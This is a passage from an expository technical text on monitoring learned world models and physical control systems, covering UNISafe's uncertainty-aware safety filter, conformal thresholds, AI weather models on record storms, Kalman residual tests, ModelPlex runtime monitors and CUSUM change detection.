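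This method can miss errors because all the networks learn from the same data. If they share a mistake, their predictions agree and the score stays low.

### Setting the threshold

A score of 0.38 can't be judged too high without a threshold. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from data and limits the rate of false alarms without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. In one of its tests, a robot arm plays Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it, and UNISafe calibrates the threshold as follows.

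1. Seo and colleagues set aside 30 recorded runs, or trajectories, that the networks never train on.
2. They compute u for every step of each trajectory, and then reduce the trajectory to a single number, the level that 90% of its steps don't exceed.
3. They sort the 30 numbers from smallest to largest.
4. They take the 28th smallest as the threshold ε. The rule is to multiply 30 + 1 by the chosen confidence of 90%, which gives 27.9, and to round up.

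A new trajectory from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the ranking, so there is at least a 28/31 chance, just over 90%, that its number is at or below the 28th. If it is, at least 90% of the trajectory's steps stay within the threshold. The procedure ranks whole trajectories because the steps within one depend on each other and are not interchangeable. Seo and colleagues also tried requiring every step to stay within the threshold, but noise in the scores then pushed ε so high that the filter accepted too many unfamiliar steps.

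The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets one might have collected. For a particular set of 30 trajectories, the chance that the true figure is below 80% is a little under one in twenty, and that would mean more than twice as many false alarms as intended. With the 500 trajectories that Seo and colleagues use for a simulated car, the true figure is nearly always within two percentage points of the target.

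The guarantee covers only false alarms. The calibration data all come from familiar situations, so they don't show how high the score rises in unfamiliar ones. Seo and colleagues argue that a step above the threshold can reliably count as unfamiliar because familiar steps rarely score that high, but this also depends on how rare unfamiliar steps are. If 1% of steps are unfamiliar and the monitor flags all of them, plus 5% of the familiar ones, about five out of six alarms are false.

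### Using the score to choose actions

A monitor that only raises an alarm does not determine what the robot should do next. UNISafe builds the score into a safety filter that checks each action a planner or human operator proposes.

The underlying world model compresses camera images into a latent state z, a list of numbers that summarises the scene, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier ℓ(z), which learns from labelled recordings, gives a negative value when the state is a failure, such as a collapsed tower. The filter then computes a safety value for each state, which, leaving out a discount factor that helps the calculation to converge, is

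V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(next state) }

V(z) is the worst margin the robot will reach from z onwards if it always chooses the safest action. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. The filter allows a proposed action if the value after it is above a small threshold δ, and otherwise replaces it with the action that leads to the highest value.

Errors in the world model's predictions carry over into V, as Seo and colleagues illustrate with a simulated car. They trained the world model without any recordings of the car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the car drives into that region, the model predicts that it will jump back to a safe place, so the filter rates the action as safe. A score based only on the predicted state also misses the error, because that state is familiar. The error is in the predicted transition, so UNISafe scores the current state and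 action together. The problem is worse for a system that searches for good actions because, as *Towards Safe World Models* notes, optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

UNISafe treats a step into unfamiliar territory as a failure by changing the margin to

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. When u exceeds ε, the second term is negative, and the step counts as a failure in the same way as a collapsed tower. Because V looks ahead, the filter also avoids familiar states from which the robot could no longer keep out of unfamiliar ones. It can therefore intervene some way before the boundary, while the robot still has a good alternative.

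There may be no such alternative, for instance if the camera image is strange from the start. UNISafe also computes u for the substitute action. If that is above the threshold too, the robot stops and waits for a person.

The networks that compute u are small and separate from the world model, so the calculation takes less than a tenth of a second on a desktop computer. Seo and colleagues also tried an ensemble of the world model's prediction component, but it identified unsafe states slightly less accurately.

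### How well UNISafe worked

The simulated car moves at a constant speed and can only steer left, steer right or go straight, so Seo and colleagues could calculate exactly which states are unsafe and check UNISafe's classifications against them. In one experiment, the training data contained 1,000 safe trajectories and no failures. UNISafe identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When Seo and colleagues replaced its score with a density score on the latent state alone, the filter identified 99% of safe states but only 56% of unsafe ones. Raising UNISafe's threshold by 0.3 above the calibrated value cut the share of unsafe states identified from 95% to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 cut the share of safe states identified from 93% to 85%.

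In another experiment, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle, and the data included 50 random trajectories, some of which hit it. LatentSafe, the same kind of filter without the uncertainty score, classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, in which the car was heading for the obstacle but could still avoid it, LatentSafe kept the car safe 63% of the time and UNISafe 82%. With 500 or more random trajectories, this advantage disappeared and both filters classified states equally well, so the score helps most when the data cover failures poorly.

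In a harder simulation, a robot arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 trajectories and tested each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
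| UNISafe with a cruder score that mixes noise and ignorance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Seo and colleagues write that UNISafe has the lowest failure rate, but the cruder score's is slightly lower. The cruder score overrides half of all actions to achieve this, and more than a quarter of its attempts run out of time as a result. Ma and colleagues want evaluations of world models to weigh unsafe acceptance against unnecessary deferral, and by that standard UNISafe is better. UNISafe is still far from safe, since one attempt in five fails. When Seo and colleagues also varied the size, weight and friction of the blocks, UNISafe reduced the failure rate from 52% to 22%, while LatentSafe only reduced it to 49%.

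The physical Jenga experiment used 720 recorded trajectories, of which 90 ended in failure. Seo and colleagues replayed on the robot 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, this time with a filter in place. The tower collapsed in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and in 8% with UNISafe. However, the test used only one arrangement of blocks, and replayed mistakes are easier to handle than an operator who reacts to the filter. In a separate demonstration, they changed the colour of the target block. The score stayed below the threshold and the robot correctly carried on. When they changed the scene much more, the robot stopped.

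Seo and colleagues state that none of this guarantees safety. The statistical guarantee covers the threshold but not the whole filter, which also depends on an approximate calculation of V. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing outside its control disturbs it. The separate networks may not reflect the world model's actual errors, and the world model can be wrong even in a situation that counts as familiar.

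### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather models are useful for studying this problem because they can be tested against decades of records. Like world models without actions, they predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests such a model on a storm stronger than any in its training data. The paper defines a gray swan as an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record.

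They worked with FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the weather six hours ahead and then predicts the next six hours from its own output. Strong cyclones have low air pressure at their centre, so they deleted from the training data every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed about a quarter of the data, including nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. For comparison, they also trained networks on the full data and on data with the same amount deleted at random but the strong storms kept. They trained five networks on each dataset and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

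One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds strengthened by 140 kilometres an hour within a day in 2023. Nearly all of the forecasts by the networks trained on strong storms reached Category 5 pressures, about a day late. All of the forecasts by the networks trained without them showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering to Category 3. Across the 20 storms, if a forecast began when the storm was already stronger than anything tropical in the training data, the networks trained without strong storms predicted that it would weaken towards the familiar range, like the simulated car that jumps back to safety. Sun and colleagues regard this as the worst type of error, a false negative, with the model "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate".

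Overall accuracy would not have given a warning, because all the networks were about equally good at global weather, cyclone tracks and the strength of weaker cyclones. A lower limit on pressure for the whole globe would also have failed, because ordinary storms outside the tropics often have pressures below 988 hectopascals, and the training data still included those. These storms did not help the networks because they work differently from tropical cyclones, and their winds depend less closely on pressure. A limit for the tropics alone would have raised an alarm, but only once the storm's pressure had fallen below that limit. Disagreement between the networks also looks unpromising as a check, because all five predicted that Lee would weaken, even though they started from different random settings, as in an ensemble.

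Sun and colleagues studied a single model because they had to train 25 networks from scratch. They expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because they learn in a similar way, but this is an extrapolation. They also tried deleting strong storms from only one ocean basin at a time. Networks trained without strong Atlantic storms, for example, still forecast that Atlantic storms would intensify, apparently because they had learned from Pacific storms.

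### A new situation that did no harm

In April 2024, an average of 60 millimetres of rain fell in twelve hours on a square of 100 by 100 kilometres around Dubai. The highest value there in the training data of three leading AI weather models was 33 millimetres. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) examined these models' forecasts of the storm in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both predicted a peak above 50 millimetres. FuXi got the timing and the place right but predicted a peak below 33 millimetres.

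The rain was unprecedented, so any monitor that compared it with local history would have raised an alarm. That alarm would have been correct for FuXi, but it would have given users a reason to distrust good forecasts from GraphCast and AIFS. How much harm a shift does therefore depends on the model as well as the weather, and a test that only compares new data with old can't determine it. Sun and colleagues suggest that the successful models had learned from similar storms of equal or greater intensity elsewhere in the northern hemisphere. Their analysis of which regions influence a forecast and their experiments with further training on modified data support this, but they didn't run the decisive test, which would be to retrain the models from scratch without those storms.

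Near Dubai, the northward wind and the humidity behind the storm were each high but within the range of the local training data. Only their combination was new, like 130 km/h on ice in the braking tests, and it carried an amount of moisture north that had no local precedent. The combination was not new in the northern hemisphere as a whole, so whether the situation counts as familiar depends on the region used for comparison. Sun and colleagues define novelty by region because AI weather models receive information about location. They then check whether similar but stronger events occurred elsewhere, which requires a person who understands which storms are similar.

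Ensemble forecasts have improved since the FourCastNet experiment, but their spread is still an unreliable measure of uncertainty about strong storms. Chalumeau and colleagues tested three recent AI models on 178 cyclones. One of them, FGN, combines four separately trained networks and adds learned random variation to each. It gave a better probability forecast of the storm's position than the leading physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But it tended to underestimate peak winds, and the spread of its forecasts did not match their actual errors, even though the models' training data included strong cyclones. For record-breaking events, the title of *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* states its finding.

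Training on more relevant data can extend a model's domain of validity. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces a model trained on global weather data and a database of historical cyclones. Its forecasts of cyclones from 2023 to 2025, including their intensity, are as accurate as those that leading operational models make a day or more later. The model can produce up to 1,000 forecasts at once, which capture rare events better than the usual 50.

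### Changes that leave the inputs alone

None of these methods can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes if the distribution of inputs stays the same, as with the phone whose battery has aged. Suppose a fleet's tyres wear out. The cars drive the same roads at the same speeds, and the friction readings describe the road and not the tyres, so their distribution doesn't change. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test still raises alarms at its usual false-alarm rate of 5%, however large the batches. An out-of-distribution score correctly rates every situation as familiar. The networks of an ensemble all learned from cars with new tyres, so they agree on a stopping distance that is now too short, and their scores exceed a conformal threshold calibrated on the old ones no more often than before.

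Unless the model has an input for tread depth, evidence of worn tires appears only when a car brakes and takes longer to stop than the model predicted.

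## Comparing the model's predictions with what then happens

Control engineers monitor aircraft, chemical plants and vehicles by running a model alongside the real machine. The model predicts each sensor reading just before it arrives, and a program checks the residual, which is the difference between the actual and predicted readings. This can catch worn tyres, and because a speed sensor gives a new reading every tenth of a second, the alarm may come while there is still time to act.

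### Running the model beside the machine

Suppose the model predicts that a braking car slows by 6 metres per second every second. At ten readings a second, each speed reading should be 0.6 m/s lower than the last. If a program started the model when the brakes came on and let it run without correcting it from later readings, the effects of bumps, gusts and small errors would add up, and the model's speed would drift away from the car's even if nothing were wrong.

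An observer prevents this drift by running a copy of the model and correcting it after every reading by adding a fraction of the residual. That fraction is called the gain. A Kalman filter is an observer that calculates the gain from the expected errors of the prediction and the sensor.

Say the prediction errs by 0.3 m/s and the sensor by 0.4 m/s, both as standard deviations. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the variance of the residual is

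S = 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25

and its standard deviation is 0.5 m/s. The gain is the prediction's share of this variance, 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. If the filter predicts 20.0 m/s and the sensor reads 21.0, the residual is 1.0. The filter raises its estimate to 20.36 m/s, and its next prediction is 19.76.

If the model and the two error sizes are right, the residuals average zero, have variance S and are independent of each other. *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (Willsky, 1984) describes the general method, in which engineers design the filter as if no abrupt change will happen and treat residuals that depart from this pattern as evidence that one has occurred.

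### How large is too large

To judge a residual r, the program squares it and divides by its expected variance:

q = r² / S

A residual of 1.0 m/s gives q = 4. If the errors follow a bell curve, q follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 for 5% of readings and 10.83 for 0.1%. At ten readings a second, a threshold of 3.84 therefore gives a false alarm about every 2 seconds, and a threshold of 10.83 about every 100 seconds. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) chooses the false-alarm rate first and computes the threshold from it. One false alarm per hundred hours requires a threshold of about 26, which corresponds to a residual of 5.1 standard deviations.

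If worn tyres reduce the car's deceleration from 6 to 4.2 m/s², the car loses 0.18 m/s less speed every tenth of a second than the model predicts. The filter corrects 36% of the residual each time, so the residual grows until the correction balances the new error, at 0.18 / 0.36 = 0.5 m/s. Within about a second, every residual is shifted by this amount, which is one standard deviation. If the deceleration falls only to 5.1 m/s², the shift is half a standard deviation.

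One such residual is not unusual, so engineers add up several. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) gives the rule for a window of K time steps with m measurements each. If the filter's assumptions hold, the sum of the q values follows a chi-squared distribution with K × m degrees of freedom. For 20 readings of one sensor, the sum then exceeds 31.4 in 5% of windows. Checking a separate window against that threshold every two seconds gives a false alarm about every 40 seconds.

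| Test | Time between false alarms | Alarm within 2 seconds if residuals shift by one standard deviation | Alarm within 2 seconds if they shift by half of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading, q above 3.84 | 2 seconds | 98% | 81% |
| Each reading, q above 10.83 | 100 seconds | 20% | 5% |
| Sum of 20 values of q above 31.4 | 40 seconds | 77% | 19% |
| Sum of 20 residuals with their signs, at the 5% level | 40 seconds | 99% | 61% |

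The alarm in the top row has a high detection rate only because it sounds so often: when nothing is wrong, it still sounds within two seconds 64% of the time. The sum of squares usually detects the larger shift but usually misses the smaller one. The signed sum of the residuals does better here because worn tyres push every residual in the same direction, and squaring discards the direction. If an error alternates in sign, the signed residuals cancel and the sum of squares is the better test. The smaller shift still matters because a car braking from 100 km/h stops in 64 metres at the predicted deceleration but in 76 metres at 5.1 m/s².

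If engineers can say in advance what might change, they can run a filter for each possibility. Willsky describes a bank of Kalman filters, each with a different model, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each model from the size of its residuals. With one filter for new tyres and one for the worn tyres, the odds move towards the correct filter by a factor of about 1.6 per reading on average. After ten seconds of braking on new tyres, the worn-tyre model's probability would be so small that, if the tyres then failed, the odds would take about ten seconds to recover. Willsky therefore sets a lower limit on each probability, between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵, and reports that its exact value matters little. A limit of 10⁻³ cuts the recovery to about a second and a half. He also found that the method worked well with noise whose distribution was far from a bell curve, since it mainly compares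 the filters with one another.

### When residuals mislead

A filter can adjust to a fault. Suppose the speed sensor suddenly reads 0.5 m/s too high. The first residual shifts by 0.5 m/s, but the filter then moves its estimate 36% of the way towards the faulty reading, so the next residual shifts by only 0.32 and the one after by 0.2. After a second, the estimate has almost the same error as the sensor. The sum over 20 readings raises an alarm in only about 9% of such cases, compared with 5% when nothing is wrong. The Kalman gain is designed to give the best estimate of the speed under the filter's assumptions, not to make faults easy to detect. *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) identifies several cases in which engineers should not use a Kalman filter to generate residuals.

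Discarding readings can also make residuals look too small. Many tracking systems reject any reading whose q exceeds a threshold, called a gate, to protect the estimate from glitches. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that the accepted readings then have a smaller average q than the textbook value, even with a perfect model. For one sensor and a gate at 3.84, the average is 0.76 instead of 1. If the residuals' true spread grew by nearly half, the average would rise to 1, and an engineer who forgot the gate would think the model still fit. The change would show up in the rejection rate, which would rise from 5% to 18%.

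Or warns that automatic tuning can make this worse. If a program keeps re-estimating the spread from accepted readings alone, the gate tightens and rejects more good readings, which lowers the next estimate. In the one-sensor example, the estimate settles at about 69% of the true spread. Or's remedy is to divide q by the contraction the gate causes, then compare the result with the textbook value.

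Residuals can also be large for harmless reasons. If speed readings arrive half a second late, the latest reading half a second into hard braking is still the speed from before braking, and the residual looks like brake failure. *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (2019) gives an example in which such a delay and an imperfect model shift the average residual away from zero, and warns that the chi-squared test then produces more false alarms and misses more faults.

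### Cancelling known disturbances

A road that slopes down by 5% reduces a car's deceleration by about 0.5 metres per second per second, which looks like the effect of slightly worn tyres in the speed residual. If a map gives the slope, the model can include it. Otherwise, an accelerometer may help, because it responds to the force of the brakes but not to gravity. A residual that compares its reading with the brake model is unaffected by the slope but still responds to worn tyres.

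More often, a disturbance affects several residuals in known proportions. If wind shifts residual A by two units for every unit that it shifts residual B, the combination A − 2B stays the same however hard the wind blows. An engineer can build such cancellations into an observer by choosing its gain. Willsky mentions a related method that uses the gain to separate the steady effects of different faults.

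Cancelling a disturbance reduces sensitivity to faults. If residuals A and B have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in A − 2B has a standard deviation of 2.2. Any fault that shifts A and B in the same two-to-one proportion as the wind also cancels out. With only one residual, removing the wind's effect completely would mean ignoring the sensor.

### Bounds in place of probabilities

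A set-based check requires only limits on the size of errors, whereas the chi-squared test depends on knowing how often errors of each size occur. Suppose the deceleration is always between 5 and 7 m/s², and a more precise speed sensor is never wrong by more than 0.2 m/s. If the sensor reads 20.0 m/s, the true speed is between 19.8 and 20.2 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the speed must have fallen by 0.5 to 0.7 m/s, to between 19.1 and 19.7 m/s.

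If the next reading is 19.8, the true speed is between 19.6 and 20.0. It also has to be in the predicted range, so it's between 19.6 and 19.7, and the next prediction is 18.9 to 19.2. If the sensor then reads 19.5, the true speed would have to be at least 19.3, which is above the predicted range. No speed fits both the reading and the prediction, so at least one of the limits is false.

While the limits hold, this check never raises a false alarm. If worn tyres reduce the deceleration to 4.2, it raises an alarm within 11 readings, whatever the sensor errors. A deceleration of 5.1 never triggers it, which is harmless if the planner always allows for a deceleration of 5. The planner and the monitor therefore have to use the same limits.

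Limits that are both true and tight are hard to find. Errors that follow a bell curve have no maximum, so any limit on sensor error is a judgement. If the engineers raise it to 1 m/s to be safe, the worst-case detection delay grows to 51 readings, or about five seconds. By then, a car braking from 100 km/h on the worn tyres has nearly stopped.

### Turning a proof into a monitor

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives the check from the safety proof, so passing it means the proof applies to what the machine has just done. The method uses hybrid models, which combine continuous motion with decisions at separate moments. Its main example is a water tank that must not overflow. The same mathematics describes a slow cart that must not cross a stop line, with position in place of water level and speed in place of flow.

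The cart is at position x, with a wall behind it at 0 and the stop line ahead at m. A controller chooses a new speed at least once every ε seconds. The model is a loop:

1. The controller chooses any speed v with −1 ≤ v ≤ (m − x)/ε.
2. The cart moves at speed v for some time t, no longer than ε, and x stays at or above 0.
3. The loop starts again.

In this model the cart can't cross the line, because it never chooses a speed that would take it past m before the next decision. The proof shows that if 0 ≤ x ≤ m holds before a pass through the loop, it still holds afterwards. The proof covers every speed the first step allows, so it also applies when a neural network chooses the speed, as long as the network stays within the limits.

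A monitor that checked only whether the cart had crossed the line would raise its alarm too late. ModelPlex checks whether the model could have produced the two latest readings. Let x be the earlier position, and let x⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ be the new position, the chosen speed and the elapsed time. The condition is that at least one run of the model leads from the earlier reading to the new one. As a logical formula, this contains a loop, a free choice and a differential equation, so it's hard to evaluate on a moving cart. A theorem prover simplifies it in advance:

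1. It replaces the loop with a single pass, since any pair of readings that fits one pass also fits the loop.
2. It turns the free choice into the condition that some speed v exists with −1 ≤ v ≤ (m − x)/ε.
3. It solves the equation of motion, which puts the cart at x + vT after a time T.
4. It substitutes the observed values v⁺ and t⁺ for v and T, so it no longer has to search for them.
5. It reduces the requirement that the cart never passes through the wall to a check of the two end positions, which is enough because the speed is constant.

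Only arithmetic remains:

−1 ≤ v⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + v⁺ · t⁺, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0

A program on the cart checks these conditions after each new reading. Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the cart starts in a safe position and every successive pair of readings satisfies the conditions, its latest position is safe too. This is because the pairs together form one run of the model, and the safety proof covers every run.

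### Checking the controller and the physics

The limit on v⁺ applies to the controller, and a program can check it before the command reaches the motors. If the line is at 10 metres, the cart is at 8 metres and ε is half a second, the limit is 4 m/s. If a learned planner then proposes 5 m/s, the monitor rejects the command and substitutes an action that the engineers have proved safe.

The equation x⁺ = x + v⁺ · t⁺ describes the cart's motion. Suppose the planner proposes 3 m/s, which is allowed. Half a second later the cart should be at 9.5 metres, but the sensor shows 9.6, perhaps because the floor slopes. A check on the controller alone would miss this because the planner obeyed its limit. The full formula, which Mitsch and Platzer call the model monitor, becomes false before the cart reaches the line, so a fallback controller can take over.

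If the planner had used the full 4 m/s and the slope had added 0.2 m/s, the cart would have been at 10.1 metres when the alarm sounded. ModelPlex therefore also has a prediction monitor, which requires a limit δ on how far the real speed can differ from the commanded one. Before each command, it checks that the worst case still ends in a safe place:

v ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ

With δ = 0.3 m/s, the planner can use at most 3.7 m/s, and the same slope takes the cart to 9.95 metres.

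Mitsch and Platzer ran the controller monitor and the model monitor together in a simulation of the water tank, with the controller making a decision every two seconds. At 4 seconds the controller chose too much inflow, and the controller monitor stopped the command. Between 12 and 14 seconds an unmodelled inflow raised the water level, even though the controller's command was within its limits. The model monitor detected this at 14 seconds, and the disturbance was small enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe.

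Engineers can also extend the formula to quantities that the model treats as constant, such as the position of the stop line, by adding the condition that these quantities have not changed.

### What ModelPlex leaves unguaranteed

The formula applies only when the sensor takes a reading. A cart could cross the line and return within half a second, and both readings would look normal. The prediction monitor rules this out if δ truly limits how far the real motion can differ from the model, because its proof covers every moment until the next decision. Without such a limit, no monitor that samples at intervals can guarantee safety. ModelPlex still detects deviations at the readings, but the fallback can then only reduce the harm.

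The exact equation also fails almost every time on a real sensor, since a reading of 9.499 metres does not equal 9.5. Mitsch and Platzer therefore put the expected errors into the model and repeat the proof. Let the measured position xₛ be within u of the true one, let the cart go at most d times as fast as commanded, and let the controller's clock run slow by a fraction c at most. The limit on speed becomes

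v ≤ (m − xₛ − u)(1 − c) / (d · ε)

With u = 0.1 metres, d = 1.05 and c = 0.01, the cart at 8 metres can travel at 3.58 m/s instead of 4 m/s. The monitor accepts any pair of readings that a disturbance within these limits could have produced. If the sensor is wrong by more than u, the formula can be true while the cart is over the line.

For models of cars and a ground robot, the software generated each controller monitor automatically in less than half a minute. These monitors contain between 78 and 163 arithmetic and logical operations, few enough for a small computer to evaluate many times a second. Full model monitors, which also check the physics, were harder to generate. For the two car systems, they required an older tool and many manual steps, and one contained 19,850 operations. Mitsch and Platzer generated a prediction monitor only for the tank, the only system they simulated with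 its monitors running. They showed that vehicle monitors can be built but did not test how often one would interrupt a real drive.

### Residuals inside a learned model

A learned world model has no explicit equation of motion to check, but its predictions can be checked. *When World Models Lie* does this in the model's latent space. At each step, the model predicts the next latent state ẑ. When the new camera images arrive, an encoder network infers a latent state z from them, and the residual e is the distance between z and ẑ. No theory gives the expected size of e, so the method estimates a radius from recent errors and keeps adjusting it with adaptive conformal inference.

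Suppose the aim is for e to exceed the radius in a fraction α = 20% of steps. The radius is the level that a fraction 1 − αₜ of past errors don't exceed, and after each step the program updates αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which widens the radius, and a step without a miss raises αₜ by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss. The fraction of misses over T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T, which is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps. This guarantee needs no assumption about the world because enough misses in a row make the radius infinite, and no error can exceed that.

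The safety filter then evaluates the worst latent state within the radius around its next prediction, instead of the prediction itself. The filter behaves almost like LatentSafe when recent errors are small and intervenes earlier when they grow. The method caps the radius using calibration trajectories, because an infinite radius would include states that could never occur and so be useless for filtering.

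The cap weakens the guarantee considerably. With the settings for the physical robot, errors may exceed the capped radius in up to 45% of steps, plus the 17/T term. This bound holds with only 75% probability, and only for trajectories that resemble the calibration ones. The practical case for the method therefore depends on its experiments.

One experiment resembles the worn-tyres example. A simulated car drives through a slippery zone where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data, although the scene looks familiar. UNISafe's networks agree both inside and outside the zone, so their score stays below the threshold until the car hits an obstacle. Another filter, ACoFi, adapts its threshold by comparing its estimate of safety with a second estimate from the same learned model. Both estimates are wrong but consistent with each other, and that car also crashes. The latent residual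 rises sharply as soon as the car enters the zone, and the filter that uses it steers the car away in time.

A simulated robot arm then had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With only the model's ordinary errors, the new method had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others. When the world model received delayed images or used the wrong time step, the new method had the highest success rate. UNISafe had fewer failures than the new method under these changes, but often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar.

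A physical robot that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin replayed recorded actions in 480 runs to compare four filters. Half of the recordings were failures that the filter should prevent, and half were successes that it should leave alone. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new method and UNISafe both prevented many failures, while LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few. When the camera images were ten steps old, about two-thirds of a second, the new method rescued twice as many runs as the best of the other filters. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the robot's limit of 67. Like the Jenga replays, these runs don't show how a planner would react to the interventions.

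The encoder receives the prediction ẑ as well as the images. A wrong prediction can therefore pull the inferred state towards itself and make the residual smaller than it should be, much as a Kalman filter's estimate gradually absorbs a sensor's bias. The residual also measures only distance, so a harmless change in lighting and a tilting vase produce the same residual if they move the latent state equally far.

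### What a small residual does not prove

A small residual is no evidence about variables that the sensors don't measure, such as the freezer's past thaw. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) distinguishes the error in predicted readings, which a program can always compute, from the error in the machine's full state, which engineers can compute only in simulation or with a separate reference system that measures the true state. *Towards Safe World Models* gives a hypothetical example of a robot near an obstacle hidden from its camera. If the model's internal state loses track of the obstacle, the model predicts a clear path. This prediction matches the camera images until the obstacle comes into view, when the robot may have too little time to stop.

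Small errors in each step can also add up to a large error over a whole plan. If a car's brakes slow it by 0.9 m/s² less than the model predicts, the model's predicted speed is off by only 0.09 m/s from one reading to the next. A planner that uses the model to look five seconds ahead misjudges the car's position by about 11 metres. A monitor can store these longer predictions and compare them with what happens, but it has to wait five seconds to check each one.

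Residuals also cover only the actions the system has tried. A driver who always brakes gently, at 1 metre per second per second, gets the predicted deceleration on new tyres, worn tyres and most icy roads, because braking that gently doesn't reach the limit of grip on any of them. Thousands of small residuals confirm the model for gentle braking but give almost no information about an emergency stop. Testing the predicted maximum deceleration requires hard braking.

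## Deciding when the accumulated evidence justifies an alarm

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single run of a statistical test, but a monitor repeats its test for as long as the system runs. If the model holds and the results are independent, the chance of no false alarm in n tests is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below one half at the 14th test and is about 0.6% after 100. A stricter test only delays the first false alarm. At ten tests a second and a false-alarm rate of one in a million, a false alarm within the first 20 hours is more likely than not.

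Pooling the readings doesn't prevent false alarms either. Suppose a program updates the average residual after every reading and raises an alarm if the average is ever more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The chance of a false alarm is 5% after one reading and about 37% after 100. It approaches certainty as readings accumulate, because the average will eventually drift past any fixed number of standard errors from zero by chance.

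A designer can accept that false alarms will happen and control how often they do by choosing the false-alarm interval γ. The standard tool for this is the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM). Alternatively, the designer can use a betting monitor, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM compares two descriptions of the same readings. For the braking car, let f₀ be the distribution of the speed residuals on new tyres and f₁ their distribution on worn ones. Measured in standard deviations, f₀ is a bell curve centred on 0. For tyres that reduce the deceleration from 6 to 4.2 m/s², f₁ is the same curve centred on 1, once the filter has settled. The evidence that a reading x gives for worn tyres is the log-likelihood ratio

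ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)) = x − ½

A residual of 2 is about 4.5 times as probable on worn tyres as on new ones, so it adds ln 4.5 ≈ 1.5 to the running total of evidence. A residual of ½ is equally probable on both and adds nothing. Readings add an average of −½ on new tyres and +½ on worn ones, so the total drifts down until the tyres wear out and then climbs.

Like the odds in Willsky's bank of filters, a plain running total would take a long time to recover after many readings on new tyres. CUSUM therefore restarts from zero whenever the total turns negative:

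Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. In the example below, the residuals are invented, b is 5, and the tyres fail after the fifth reading.

| Reading | Tyres | Residual x | Evidence x − ½ | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | new | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | new | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | new | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | new | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 5 | new | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0.2 |
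| 6 | worn | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 7 | worn | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| 8 | worn | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 9 | worn | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | worn | −0.1 | −0.6 | 2.9 |
| 11 | worn | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 12 | worn | 1.3 | 0.8 | 5.1 |

The alarm comes at the seventh reading on worn tyres, although no single residual is unusual. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that W always equals the largest total from starting the count at any past reading. The program therefore accounts for every time the tyres might have failed while storing only one number.

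### The shortest possible delay

The average evidence per reading after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart:

D = ∫ f₁(x) ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)) dx

D is zero if the distributions are identical. For a bell curve that shifts by μ standard deviations, D is μ²/2, which gives ½ for the worn tyres.

The mathematician Gary Lorden used D to work out how quickly any test can react. His early work on change detection grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. He showed that if a test's false-alarm interval is at least γ, its average delay in the worst case can't be much less than

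ln γ / D

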